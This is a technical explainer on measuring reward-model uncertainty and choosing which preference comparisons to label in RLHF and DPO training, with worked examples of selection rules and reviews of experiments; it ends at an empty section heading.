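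The method needs one matrix, with as many rows and columns as the vector has entries. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out the factor *p*(1 − *p*), so that developers can update the matrix after each label without recalculating the whole sum. The estimate then depends only on which pairs people have labelled, not on their answers, so the uncertainty keeps shrinking even if people repeatedly contradict the reward model. The formula also assumes that the features are fixed and that a weighted sum of them can express people's preferences, so it misses the same uncertainty that the small heads miss.

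### The policy's own entropy

With DPO, developers sometimes measure uncertainty by the entropy of the policy's responses to a prompt, which is the average of −log π(y|x) over those responses. The entropy is 2.08 if eight answers are equally likely, and close to zero if the policy nearly always gives the same answer. Developers can estimate it by generating several responses, which they often need as candidates for labelling anyway.

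Entropy measures how varied the policy's responses are, not uncertainty about which response people would prefer. A request for a cat's name has high entropy because thousands of names would do. A student that always gives the same wrong date for a battle has low entropy, even though a correction would be useful. Longer answers also tend to have higher entropy, because the log-probabilities are summed over more words. According to Shen and colleagues, Muldrew and colleagues combine entropy with the size of the predicted reward gap.

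Dropout, which switches off random units in a network, can also be used to measure disagreement with a single DPO policy. *RewardUQ* applies 20 random patterns of dropout just before the policy's final layer, calculates the implicit reward under each, and uses the spread of these rewards as the uncertainty. This takes much less computation than training 20 policies, but Osband and colleagues cite several studies in which dropout gave very poor estimates.

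### Gleave and Irving's test on human labels

Gleave and Irving tested whether using an ensemble's disagreement to choose comparisons could reduce the number of human labels a language reward model needs. They used 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts from OpenAI's 2020 project, and hid each label until the program selected that pair. The reward models started from a pretrained language model with 417 million parameters.

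At each step the program drew 16 pairs at random, chose one by a selection rule, and revealed its label, up to 4,096 labels in total. The first rule chose the pair whose prediction was closest to 50%. The second chose the pair on which the ensemble's predicted probabilities varied most. The third, Thompson sampling, picked a member of the ensemble at random and chose the pair that member gave the highest reward. Over five runs, none of the three was significantly more accurate than random selection on unseen Reddit summaries. They also did not beat random selection on summaries of news articles, or after only 1,024 labels.

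This may have happened because the uncertainty estimates were bad, because the rules made poor use of good estimates, or because the pairs were all about equally informative, in which case no rule could beat random selection. To test the estimates separately, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the true preferences. They drew simulated labels from those predictions and trained new ensembles on a subset. Because they knew the true probability for every pair, they could measure each ensemble's error exactly and check whether it was larger where the members disagreed more.

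The ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to its error. The rank correlation between them was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so even the best ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Larger language models gave slightly better estimates, and varying the training data between members made no significant difference. The predicted probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated, meaning that people chose a summary about as often as the reward model predicted.

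Gleave and Irving conclude that the failure was largely due to poor uncertainty estimates. Part of their reasoning is that the variance rule had worked in 2017. They suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because all were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Staying close to that model lets each member learn from few labels, but it also leaves the members with the same gaps.

The experiment is limited evidence about selection in general. It covered one narrow task and used only existing pairs, although newly generated pairs might have been more informative. There was also little room for improvement, since even with the full training set, the 417-million-parameter reward model agreed with people on only about 62% of the Reddit comparisons.

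### Whether more varied members solve the problem

The most direct way to make ensemble members less alike is to pretrain them separately. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five networks from different random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each network five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. They used human comparisons to train the reward models for Reddit summaries and assistant dialogue. All 25 had similar accuracy on data like their training data. On data unlike it, reward models with different pretraining disagreed much more than those with the same pretraining, as Gleave and Irving's explanation predicts.

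This variety helped to identify good responses. For Reddit summaries at the largest model size, an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models chose summaries that beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same human labels judged the comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues did not use disagreement among the reward models to decide which pairs people should label.

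Ensemble members that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. When policies were trained against the reward models, the share of assistant answers that contained a list rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the training data, and every member rewarded the change. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. They suggest that dropout and epistemic neural networks may also underestimate it there. This is a serious problem for choosing which pairs to label, because labels are often most useful on the pairs least like the training data.

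Other results suggest that sharing a pretrained network does not always ruin the estimates. Osband and colleagues, including Irving, fine-tuned the language model BERT on standard text-classification tasks and used an epinet to choose the training examples. On one task, this needed only half the labels to match the accuracy of training on the full set. Contrary to the 2022 result, they found that ordinary ensembles and dropout could also help when well tuned. But people mostly agree on the answers to these tasks, so label noise was probably a smaller problem than in comparisons of summaries.

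The heads used by Dwaracherla and colleagues share even more than Gleave and Irving's ensemble members, yet choosing pairs with them clearly beat choosing at random. If similarity were the whole explanation, the heads should have done worse. But unlike Gleave and Irving, Dwaracherla and colleagues used simulated labels and could choose each pair from 100 newly generated responses, so their success can't be credited to the penalty that keeps the heads different.

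*RewardUQ* compared ensembles of heads, ensembles of LoRA models, dropout and a last-layer formula on several datasets. No method was consistently best, and the size and earlier training of the underlying language model mattered most. The paper did not test label selection either. A direct test of Gleave and Irving's explanation would repeat their selection experiment with ensemble members that share pretraining and with members that do not. None of these papers ran this test, although Eisenstein and colleagues have released their 15 pretrained networks, so it could skip pretraining, the step that takes the most compute.

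### Checking an estimate before relying on it

A team can test an estimator on labelled pairs held out of training before it pays for new labels. The usual first check is calibration. The team groups the pairs by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each group with how often people chose that response. The expected calibration error is

error = sum over groups of (share of pairs in the group) × |average prediction − observed share|

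A reward model might have an average prediction of 60% on 40% of pairs, where people agree with it 58% of the time, and 90% on the rest, where people agree with it 78% of the time. Its calibration error would be 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.08. *RewardUQ* set an upper limit of 0.05 on this error when choosing settings.

Response order can distort this check. Preference data often list the chosen response in a fixed position, as in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), where the second item always wins. The observed share is then 100% in every group. *RewardUQ* solves this by including every pair in both orders with opposite labels.

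Calibration is necessary but far from sufficient. If each pair is counted in both orders, a reward model that predicts 50% every time has a calibration error of zero, yet it is useless for choosing which pairs to judge. It also helps to count confident errors. *RewardUQ* gives each response a range of plausible rewards and calls a prediction confident if the two responses' ranges do not overlap. A good estimator makes many confident predictions, and few of them are wrong.

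Next, the team should measure the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and error, as Gleave and Irving did. A single human label is a poor measure of error, because a correct prediction of 50% still looks wrong half the time. The team can instead have several people label each held-out pair, or repeat the simulation with a reward model trained on all its existing labels. The simulation needs no new labels, but its results depend on how well that reward model represents people. The estimator should have a clearly higher correlation with error than the prediction's closeness to 50%, which requires no extra computation.

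An ensemble can also be tested on how well it predicts several labels at once. Suppose that, for two translation pairs of the same kind, half the members give the first response a 90% chance of being chosen in each pair and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50% for each pair, but the ensemble gives a 41% chance that people choose the first response both times. A single model that predicts 50% for each pair would give 25%. If people do choose the first response both times, the ensemble's loss is 0.89 and the single model's is 1.39. Dwaracherla and colleagues ran a test of this type after training on 40,000 simulated labels. Their ten heads and a single reward model predicted single labels about equally well, but the heads did much better on joint predictions.

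All these checks can give reassuring results if the held-out pairs resemble the training data, so the team should also leave an entire type of prompt, such as translation, out of training and compare the estimated uncertainty on those prompts with that on familiar ones. If the uncertainty is no higher on the unfamiliar prompts, a rule that selects pairs by uncertainty will not prioritise pairs from those prompts for human judgement.

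## Choosing which comparisons to label

Suppose a team has 20,000 prompts, a program that writes eight responses to each, and money for 1,000 human labels. Eight responses make 28 pairs, so there are 560,000 possible pairs, and people will label only one in 560. The team has to choose the prompts, and then the two responses to show for each. It can also skip pairs for which the reward model already predicts the answer with confidence. Uncertainty estimates help with these choices but don't determine them, because selection rules have different goals and some lead to opposite choices.

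### Choosing prompts

One approach is to prefer prompts for which the policy's entropy is high, meaning that its responses vary a lot. For Reddit summaries, Muldrew and colleagues drew 8,192 prompts at random, kept the 2,048 with the highest entropy, had the policy write two summaries for each, and used a further rule to choose 128 pairs for labelling. Used alone, the entropy rule improved the win rate little. After 512 labels from GPT-4, an 805-million-parameter policy had a win rate of 58% against human-written summaries, compared with 56% for random selection, with standard errors of about one point. On film reviews, both selection methods gave a win rate of 84% after 512 labels. The entropy rule also added computation, because estimating the entropy took eight responses per prompt.

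Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, choose prompts with a reward model instead. It scores several responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns each pair of scores into a probability *p* that one response is preferred. They then calculate

preference variance = average over all pairs of ( *p* − 0.5 )²

Preference variance is 0 if the reward model rates all the responses equally, and approaches 0.25 as the reward model becomes certain of the winner in every pair. A question about whether the model is an AI has low preference variance, because the answers hardly differ. A request for help with hacking has high preference variance if some responses comply and others refuse.

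Two prompts can have the same largest reward gap but different preference variances. Suppose four responses to one prompt score 0 and a fifth scores −4, while the responses to another prompt score 2, 2, 0, −2 and −2. The largest gap is 4 for both prompts, but the preference variance is 0.09 for the first and 0.15 for the second, because more of the second prompt's response pairs have a clear winner.

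Guo and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with DPO on half the prompts in a dataset. A reward model provided the labels, and for each prompt they used the responses it scored highest and lowest. Training on the half with the highest preference variance gave length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 that were 0.2 to 3.4 points higher than training on a random half. In all six comparisons, choosing prompts by their largest reward gap gave ordinary win rates 1 to 2 points lower than choosing them by preference variance.

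The paper's most striking result is that training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance gave a win rate of 37.0%, against 36.4% for the full dataset. The paper describes the labels as human, but UltraFeedback's judgements come from GPT-4. It also doesn't test a random 10% of prompts, so the result could mean that high-variance prompts are the best ones to train on, or that any tenth of this dataset is enough.

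Guo and colleagues also offer a proof that the DPO update for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, calculated from the policy's implicit rewards. This is hard to reconcile with the start of DPO training, when the implicit rewards are all zero. The preference variance is then zero for every prompt, yet every pair has a weight of one half and the policy does learn. The bound could hold at that point only if people were equally likely to prefer either response. Even where the bound holds, a high preference variance allows a large update but doesn't guarantee one, so the support for the rule comes from the experiments.

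### Choosing two responses to a prompt

Suppose a reward model predicts these rewards for four responses, with the standard deviation of each prediction in brackets: A 2.0 (0.3), B 1.8 (0.3), C 0.5 (1.2) and D −1.5 (0.4). Confidence bounds one standard deviation either side of each prediction are 1.7 to 2.3 for A, 1.5 to 2.1 for B, −0.7 to 1.7 for C and −1.9 to −1.1 for D.

The lower bound on A's lead over B is A's lowest value minus B's highest, or 1.7 − 2.1 = −0.4. The upper bound is A's highest value minus B's lowest, or 2.3 − 1.5 = 0.8. The logistic function converts these bounds into a 40.1% and a 69.0% chance that people prefer A. The table shows the same calculation for every pair.

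| Pair | Predicted gap | Range of the gap | Chance that people prefer the first | Width of that range, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.8 | 40.1% to 69.0% | 28.9 |
| A, C | 1.5 | 0.0 to 3.0 | 50.0% to 95.3% | 45.3 |
| A, D | 3.5 | 2.8 to 4.2 | 94.3% to 98.5% | 4.3 |
| B, C | 1.3 | −0.2 to 2.8 | 45.0% to 94.3% | 49.3 |
| B, D | 3.3 | 2.6 to 4.0 | 93.1% to 98.2% | 5.1 |
| C, D | 2.0 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 59.9% to 97.3% | 37.5 |

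Write L(i, j) for the lower bound on the chance that people prefer response *i* to response *j*, and U(i, j) for the upper bound. Six selection rules then make these choices:

| Rule | Pair it selects | Choice here |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | The smallest predicted gap, ignoring its sign | A and B |
| InfoMax | The largest U(i, j) − L(i, j) | B and C |
| Double Thompson sampling | The best response in one random draw of the rewards, and the best in another | Usually A and B |
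| MaxMinLCB | The *i* whose smallest L(i, j) is largest, and the *j* that gives this smallest value | A and B |
| DRTS | The best response in one random draw, and the worst in another | Usually A and D |
| DeltaUCB | The largest U(i, j) | A and D |

The smallest-margin rule is meant to settle close calls, so it selects A and B, whose predicted gap is only 0.2, and ignores the standard deviations. Gleave and Irving used this rule to choose the predictions closest to 50% and found no significant gain over random selection. Shen and colleagues call it entropy sampling, meaning the entropy of the label, not of the policy's responses.

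InfoMax is meant to reduce model uncertainty as much as possible. It selects B and C, whose range of 49.3 points is the widest in the table. When Dwaracherla and colleagues used the rule with their ten heads, they selected the pair on which the heads' predicted probabilities varied most, which serves the same purpose. The quality of the responses doesn't affect the choice. If C and D both had very uncertain rewards but were clearly worse than A, the rule might still use a label to find out which of the two was better.

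Double Thompson sampling concentrates on responses that might be the best. Dwaracherla and colleagues picked one of the ten heads at random and took the response it scored highest, then kept picking heads until one scored a different response highest. In the example, if the rewards vary independently and follow normal distributions, A has the highest reward in about 60% of draws, B in 30% and C in 10%. The rule therefore pairs A with B about 70% of the time and A with C a little over 20%. The uncertain response C gets some labels because it could be the best, while D gets almost none. With simulated labellers, this rule performed best of those Dwaracherla and colleagues tried, ahead of InfoMax, and needed far fewer labels than random selection.

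For each response, MaxMinLCB finds the rival against which the lower bound on its chance of winning is lowest. It then selects the response whose lowest bound is highest and pairs it with that rival. A's lowest bound is 40.1%, against B. B's is 31.0%, against A, since 1.5 − 2.3 = −0.8. The lowest bounds for C and D, both against A, are 4.7% and 1.5%. The rule therefore selects A and pairs it with B. Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause proposed it in *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (2024) for bandit problems in which a program repeatedly chooses among options and learns only from comparisons between them. They report that it consistently did better than existing algorithms on these problems, and prove that it loses little compared with always choosing the best option.

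Melikidze and colleagues introduced DRTS and DeltaUCB with ActiveUltraFeedback. Both methods follow the delta learning hypothesis and favour pairs with a large gap in quality. DRTS, short for double reverse Thompson sampling, usually pairs A with D, because D is the worst response in about 94% of draws. DeltaUCB selects A and D because their upper bound, 98.5%, is the highest in the table. Because it ranks pairs by upper bound, it can select an uncertain response if the gap might be very large.

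These choices depend on how wide the confidence bounds are. With two standard deviations instead of one, DeltaUCB selects C and D, whose gap could now be as large as 5.2, compared with 4.9 for A and D. MaxMinLCB pairs A with C, because C might now beat A by up to 1.5, while B might beat A by only up to 1.0. InfoMax still selects B and C. Developers usually choose the number of standard deviations, so two teams using the same rule can send quite different pairs to their labellers.

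### Rules that use the policy's implicit rewards

DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, but the policy's implicit rewards can take its place. Muldrew and colleagues select the pairs with the largest implicit reward gap. They argue that confident errors have the most weight in the DPO update, so finding them should speed up learning. They found that the policy was confidently wrong on many of the pairs chosen this way, whereas its predictions on randomly selected pairs were spread fairly evenly.

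They tested the rule on two policies with about 800 million parameters, using GPT-4 as the labeller and running each method nine times. The table gives the win rates against the untrained model for film reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts.

| Task and number of labels | Random | Largest implicit gap | Entropy, then largest implicit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
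| Film reviews, 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries, 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Reddit summaries, 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

On film reviews, the gap rule with 512 labels came within a point of random selection with 768, so random selection needed nearly 1.5 times as many labels to do as well. Choosing prompts by entropy first helped a little on film reviews but not consistently on summaries, so Muldrew and colleagues recommend the gap rule alone. None of the rules made a difference to the first 128 labels. The gap rule could not have, because every implicit gap is zero before training.

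Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, also start from the size of the DPO update but reach the opposite choice. They object that rules like the one above rely on a guess about which response people will prefer. Their own rule considers both possible labels. If the policy predicts a probability *p* that people prefer the first response, the update is proportional to 1 − *p* if they do and to *p* if they don't. The Sharpe ratio, which investors use to weigh returns against risk, divides the average of these two sizes by their standard deviation. If both labels are equally likely, this simplifies to

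Sharpe ratio = 0.5 / |*p* − 0.5|

A second version takes *p* itself as the chance of each label, and simplifies to 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)) / |2*p* − 1|. If the rewards in the earlier example were implicit rewards, the pair A and B would have a ratio of about 10 in both versions, while the pair A and D would have a ratio of 1.1 in the first and 0.4 in the second. The ratio is highest in both versions when *p* is closest to 50%, so both always select the pair with the smallest implicit reward gap.

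The aim is to avoid pairs such as a sensible answer and gibberish, where the update would be large only if people chose the gibberish, which is unlikely. However, the full size of an update also depends on how differently the policy's parameters affect the two responses, and that factor cancels when the average is divided by the standard deviation. Two answers that differ only by a comma can therefore get the same score as two quite different answers with the same implicit gap.

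Belakaria and colleagues tested the rule on existing preference datasets, including Anthropic's human comparisons, and hid each label until the rule selected the pair. They used less than 18% of the available pairs and trained models with up to 8 billion parameters. The rule improved win rates over their baseline by up to 5%. Two rules that make opposite choices have therefore both outperformed their baselines.

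### Near ties against clear gaps

The argument for labelling near ties comes from the Fisher information, which includes the factor *p*(1 − *p*). This factor is 0.25 at a tie and about 0.03 at a gap of 3.5, so considering it alone, a label on a tie is nearly nine times as informative as one at that gap.

But the information also grows with the difference between the two responses, in the last-layer formula as the square of the distance between their feature vectors. Suppose two answers differ only in punctuation, at a distance of 0.1, and the reward model predicts a tie. The information is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025. For two answers at a distance of 2 with a gap of 3.5 in predicted reward, it is 0.0285 × 4 = 0.11, about 45 times as much. The most informative pairs are very different answers with nearly equal predicted rewards, such as a short correct explanation and a long one with examples.

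The strongest support for near ties comes from Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They point out that many earlier methods consider how wide the range of a predicted gap is but not where it lies. A wide range that lies entirely above zero leaves no doubt about which response is better. A narrower one that includes zero does. Their greedy rule selects the pair with the largest

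remaining uncertainty = half-width of the range − |predicted gap|

For A and B this is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and for B and C it is 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2. For A and D it is 0.7 − 3.5 = −2.8, and the negative value means the bounds already show which is better. The rule selects A and B here, but with bounds of two standard deviations it selects B and C, which score 1.7 against 1.0 for A and B. The rule therefore combines the smallest-margin rule with a preference for uncertain pairs, and the confidence level sets the balance between the two.

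Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's human comparisons. They used a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained only a final layer on its features, and revealed labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on the pairs the greedy rule selected predicted unseen human choices more accurately than those from five other selection methods, including random selection. The smallest-margin rule improved slowly at first but eventually came close to the greedy rule, while a rule based on Fisher information did well early and then stopped improving. This experiment provides better evidence for labelling near ties than most do, because people supplied the labels, but the reward models were simple and it used only existing pairs.

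Ordering every pair correctly may be the wrong goal, because some errors matter more than others. A policy that follows the reward model loses only 0.2 in reward if the model ranks B above A, but 3.5 if it ranks D above A. Zhao and Jun count both errors equally, and they leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the policy trained on it.

With DPO, the value of a pair can be worked out more directly. Let *q* be the share of people who prefer the first response, and *p* the policy's predicted share. A label for the first response pushes the policy towards it with weight 1 − *p*, and a label for the second pushes the other way with weight *p*. The average push is then

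*q*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* − *p*

At the start of training, *p* is 50% for every pair. If the true gap is 0.2, *q* is 55% and the average push is 0.05. If the true gap is 3.5, *q* is 97% and the average push is 0.47, about nine times as large. Each label on the first pair causes an update just as large as a label on the second, but 45 in 100 of those updates go in the wrong direction, so most of their effect cancels. An untrained policy therefore learns more per label from pairs with clear gaps, provided that the responses differ equally in other ways.

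The formula may also explain how opposite rules can both succeed. The policy learns most from a label where its preferences differ from people's, which no rule can observe in advance. A pair with a large implicit gap is useful if the policy ranks it wrongly, and nearly useless if the policy ranks it correctly. Going by weight alone, such pairs give larger average updates than ties only if the policy ranks more than half of them wrongly. A small implicit gap means that the policy does not yet favour either response, but people may still strongly prefer one, so the pairs that Belakaria and colleagues select can include many with a clear winner. DeltaUCB and DRTS avoid this ambiguity by taking the gap from a reward model, which can detect a difference before the policy has learned it.

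The two sides of the dispute are thus partly discussing different models. Near ties suit fitting a reward model, which needs labels it could not predict, while clear gaps suit training a policy with DPO, which needs labels that correctly identify the better output. But if a reward model already predicts with 97% confidence that people prefer A to D, it can label that pair itself, and the team can keep its human labels for other pairs.

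### Declining to ask

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) turns this into a procedure for DPO. The program calculates the implicit reward gap for each pair and obtains a label if the gap is below a threshold. Otherwise, it trains on the policy's own prediction as the label. With a threshold of 2, for instance, it would obtain labels only for pairs on which the policy's prediction is less than 88% certain. Ji and colleagues report that this matched ordinary DPO with about half as many labels, which they took from existing preference data.

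This procedure skips pairs on which the policy is confidently wrong, which Muldrew and colleagues deliberately seek out. Training on the policy's own predictions then strengthens these mistakes. A team can guard against this by having people label a small random sample of the skipped pairs and checking how often the labels agree with the policy.

Declining to request a label is particularly useful when pairs arrive one at a time, for example from users of a chat system. A threshold allows an immediate decision, whereas ranking requires having all the candidates first. Zhao and Jun tested a threshold rule that went through the pairs in random order and selected the first whose lower bound on the gap was below 0.1. They measured the gap as the chosen response minus the rejected one, so a low bound could reveal that the reward model had ranked the pair wrongly. The rule did worse than their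 greedy one even with this information, which no team would have before labelling.

### Avoiding repetition within a batch

Teams usually send labellers many pairs at once. If a rule scores each pair separately, the labels for the 100 highest-scoring pairs may all give nearly the same information, such as whether people prefer a summary with a polite opening. Labels after the first few would then add little. Muldrew and colleagues score pairs separately when selecting their 128, and suggest measuring batch diversity as a future improvement.

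Shen and colleagues instead score the batch as a whole, using a method from classical statistics called D-optimal design. It selects the set of pairs that maximises the determinant of the Fisher information:

score of a batch = det( sum over its pairs of *p*(1 − *p*) · *d dᵀ* )

Here *d* is again the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The determinant is large only if the batch provides information in every direction. Suppose the vectors have one entry for tone and one for legal accuracy. Two pairs that differ only in tone, each with a predicted tie, give 0.5 for tone and nothing for legal accuracy, so the determinant is 0.5 × 0 = 0. Replacing one of them with a pair that differs only in legal accuracy, also with a predicted tie, gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.06. Even if the reward model is 90% sure of the result for the legal pair, the determinant is 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.02, which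 is still higher than for the two tone pairs that the smallest-margin rule would have chosen.

A second version adds the information from earlier labels before taking the determinant. If people have already labelled 100 even pairs about tone and none about legal accuracy, the determinant starts at 26 × 1 = 26, with λ = 1 as before. Two more even pairs about tone would raise it only to 26.5. Two legal pairs, each with a 90% prediction, would raise it to 26 × 1.18 = 30.7. This version therefore favours pairs about questions that earlier labels have left largely unanswered.

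Finding the exact best batch is impossible at a realistic scale because there are too many ways to choose 125 pairs from 20,000. Shen and colleagues approximate it by starting from the whole pool and calculating how much the determinant would change with each pair's weight. They then take the pairs with the largest values. This favours pairs whose outputs differ in ways that are uncommon in the pool, but it doesn't check whether the chosen pairs are similar to one another.

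Suppose the pool contains 900 pairs about tone and 100 about legal accuracy, all predicted to be ties. Each legal pair gets nine times the value of a tone pair, so a batch of ten would contain only legal pairs, and its determinant would be zero. The exact solution would contain five of each. Shen and colleagues also describe a random version that draws pairs with probability proportional to their values. The two groups have equal total value here, so the random version would select about five of each on average.

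They compared eight selection rules, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Existing reward models supplied the labels. Each new reward model was a small network that took a language model's numerical summary of the text as input, so retraining it on 10,000 labels took minutes. Reward models trained on comparisons chosen by the two D-optimal rules ranked new responses most accurately and gave the most stable results. These two rules also did better with smaller batches, because the reward model was updated more often. The other rules showed no clear trend with batch size.

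BatchBALD also scores the batch as a whole. It measures how much the labels together should reduce model uncertainty, so a near copy of a pair already in the batch adds little. But it was one of the less stable rules, so scoring the whole batch doesn't guarantee a good result. Shen and colleagues suggest that D-optimal design works well because the reward is already close to a weighted sum of the language model's features.

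They also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. A labeller might judge whether a recipe answers one request better than a poem answers another. This greatly increases the number of possible pairs and gives the reward model information about rewards across prompts, which comparisons within a single prompt can't supply. Allowing these comparisons made labels more useful in most cases, particularly under the smallest-margin rule. But the labels came from a reward model, and people may find it much harder to make such comparisons consistently.

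### What the theoretical guarantees promise

Mathematical guarantees for selection rules depend on strong assumptions, usually that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features. The features stay fixed and only the weights are learned, so this setting is closer to training a final layer on a frozen network than to training a whole language model.

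*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) selects the pair whose predicted gap is most uncertain, given the labels so far. Its guarantee limits how far, on the worst prompt, the reward of the response the trained model picks can fall below that of the best available response. According to Zhao and Jun, limits of this type typically shrink in proportion to *d*/√*T*, where *T* is the number of labels, so halving the limit takes four times as many labels. The guarantee covers the hardest problem that fits the assumptions and gives no faster rate for easier ones.

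Ji and colleagues prove guarantees for active proximal policy optimization (APPO), a theoretical version of their method that collects a label only when its uncertainty about a pair is above a threshold. They assume that, for every prompt, the best response's reward is at least Δ higher than that of any worse response. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of labels then grows at most in proportion to *d*²/Δ², and the total reward lost by choosing worse responses during training grows at most in proportion to *d*²/Δ. Halving the smallest gap therefore quadruples the limit on labels, even if only one prompt has a gap that small. The proof does not directly cover the version they tested on language models, which uses the implicit reward gap to decide which pairs to label.

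Zhao and Jun account for how difficult each pair is. They assume a fixed set of pairs with no exact ties, and aim to identify the better response in every pair with high probability. A pair with a true gap of ε needs a number of labels roughly proportional to 1/ε². Suppose there are 100 pairs, each testing a different feature, with a gap of 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the last. A rule that reduces uncertainty evenly keeps collecting labels for all 100 pairs until the hardest is settled, so its labels grow as *d*/ε², which is 10,000 here. The greedy rule stops collecting labels for each easy pair once that pair is settled, so its labels grow as *d* + 1/ε², which is 200. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they only show how the two rules scale.

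Zhao and Jun also prove that, for their more elaborate algorithm, the leading term in the number of labels is close to the minimum that any method could achieve, though how close depends on the largest gap in the set. The other terms can be enormous. With 100 features, the warm-up phase alone requires more than 100 million labels under their formula. The algorithm also has to collect its chosen labels a second time at the end, because the confidence bounds in the proof don't hold for labels chosen in response to earlier ones. The greedy rule needs neither step, but its advantage is proved only for the simplified case in which each pair tests a separate feature.

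## Running the cycle of selection, labelling and retraining

Applying a selection rule is one step in a repeating cycle. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard version, in which, after each round of labelling, the program refits the reward model to all labels so far and trains the policy against it. A team with money for 1,000 labels must decide how to begin, how many labels to buy in each round, how many responses to generate per prompt, how often to update the two models, and when to stop.

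### The first labels

Before any labels arrive, the reward model has no basis for estimating its uncertainty. Researchers call this the cold start, and according to *ActiveLLM* (2024) it leads to selections that are random or worse. They can be worse than random because a bad estimate may repeatedly favour the same kind of unhelpful example. *DEUCE* (2025), which reviews cold-start methods for text classification, points out that uncertainty taken from a language model's probabilities may reflect how unusual a text is, not how hard the task is. A request in archaic English would then look uncertain even if everyone would choose the same answer.

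The usual solution is to pick the first examples at random. *Active Learning via Classifier Impact and Greedy Selection for Interactive Image Retrieval* (2024) notes this practice, although its own selection method beat random choice on a toy problem that began with only seven labelled examples. A language model can also choose the first examples. In an experiment from *ActiveLLM*, GPT-4 picked the first 50 training sentences for a sentiment classifier, and an ordinary uncertainty rule picked the rest. Starting with GPT-4's choices helped until about 100 labels, where performance levelled off.

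In the experiments by Muldrew and colleagues, no selection rule made a difference over the first 128 preference labels. A team therefore seems to lose little by drawing its first 100 pairs at random, and doing so gives it a fair sample on which to check its uncertainty estimates.

Teams can also train their first reward model on existing labels. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes a cycle for open-source groups, which usually can't afford to have people judge new responses during training. Its developers trained a preference model on public datasets and used it in place of people. A team with labellers could use a similar model to select pairs for them to judge from the first round. The model's estimates will be least reliable for prompts unlike those in the public data.

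In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari and colleagues show which pairs of responses their ensemble of reward heads selects before it is trained on any labels. They generated 16 answers to a prompt asking for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. The untrained heads' predictions differed least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for "positive" and "Neutral". Each head includes a fixed random network, which probably gives similar scores to responses that the language model represents similarly. Selecting pairs by disagreement can therefore avoid near copies at this stage, but it can't identify which differences people care about.

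Early labels also affect which examples are chosen later, so mistakes in them can persist. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) tested what happens when the preferences behind the answers suddenly change. With ten features to learn, both active methods then did about as well as random questions or worse, because they had chosen their questions based on outdated answers. With five features, one of the two overtook random questions within 20 further comparisons. Changing the labelling instructions after the first batch could have a similar effect, so they are best settled before selection begins.

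### Batch size and the wait for annotators

Small batches let the program use each label sooner. With batches of 50, it can use people's judgements of the first 50 pairs to choose the second 50, whereas with one batch of 1,000 it has to choose every pair without any judgements. Shen and colleagues found that their D-optimal rules worked better with smaller batches for this reason.

Asghari and colleagues used reward models, which produce labels almost instantly, but human labellers take longer. If a labelling firm needs three days to return a batch, and retraining and selection take another day, each round lasts four days. Collecting 1,000 labels would then take 80 days in batches of 50, but only 16 days in batches of 250. With the batches of 64 that Asghari and colleagues used, collecting 20,000 labels would take 313 rounds, or almost three and a half years.

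A team could shorten the wait by keeping 64 people on call. If each took five minutes over a comparison, labelling for the 313 rounds would take about 26 hours, but the labellers would sit idle while the models updated. The program could send out the next batch while the labellers are still working on the previous one. This keeps everyone busy, but the program then chooses every batch without the latest labels, from responses generated by a policy at least one version old.

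Lambert names two main difficulties with preference data. It is expensive and complex to collect, and it needs to be collected on responses from the model being trained. Delay makes it harder to address both. Large, infrequent batches are easier to organise, but more of the labels concern responses that the model would no longer generate.

Batches can vary in size. Adding 100 labels doubles a training set of 100 but enlarges one of 5,000 by only 2%. A team with a budget of 1,000 labels could therefore collect them in five rounds of 100, 100, 200, 400 and 200, which puts most of the updates early, when each batch changes the reward model most. The larger batches need a selection rule that avoids repetitive examples.

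### How many responses to generate for each prompt

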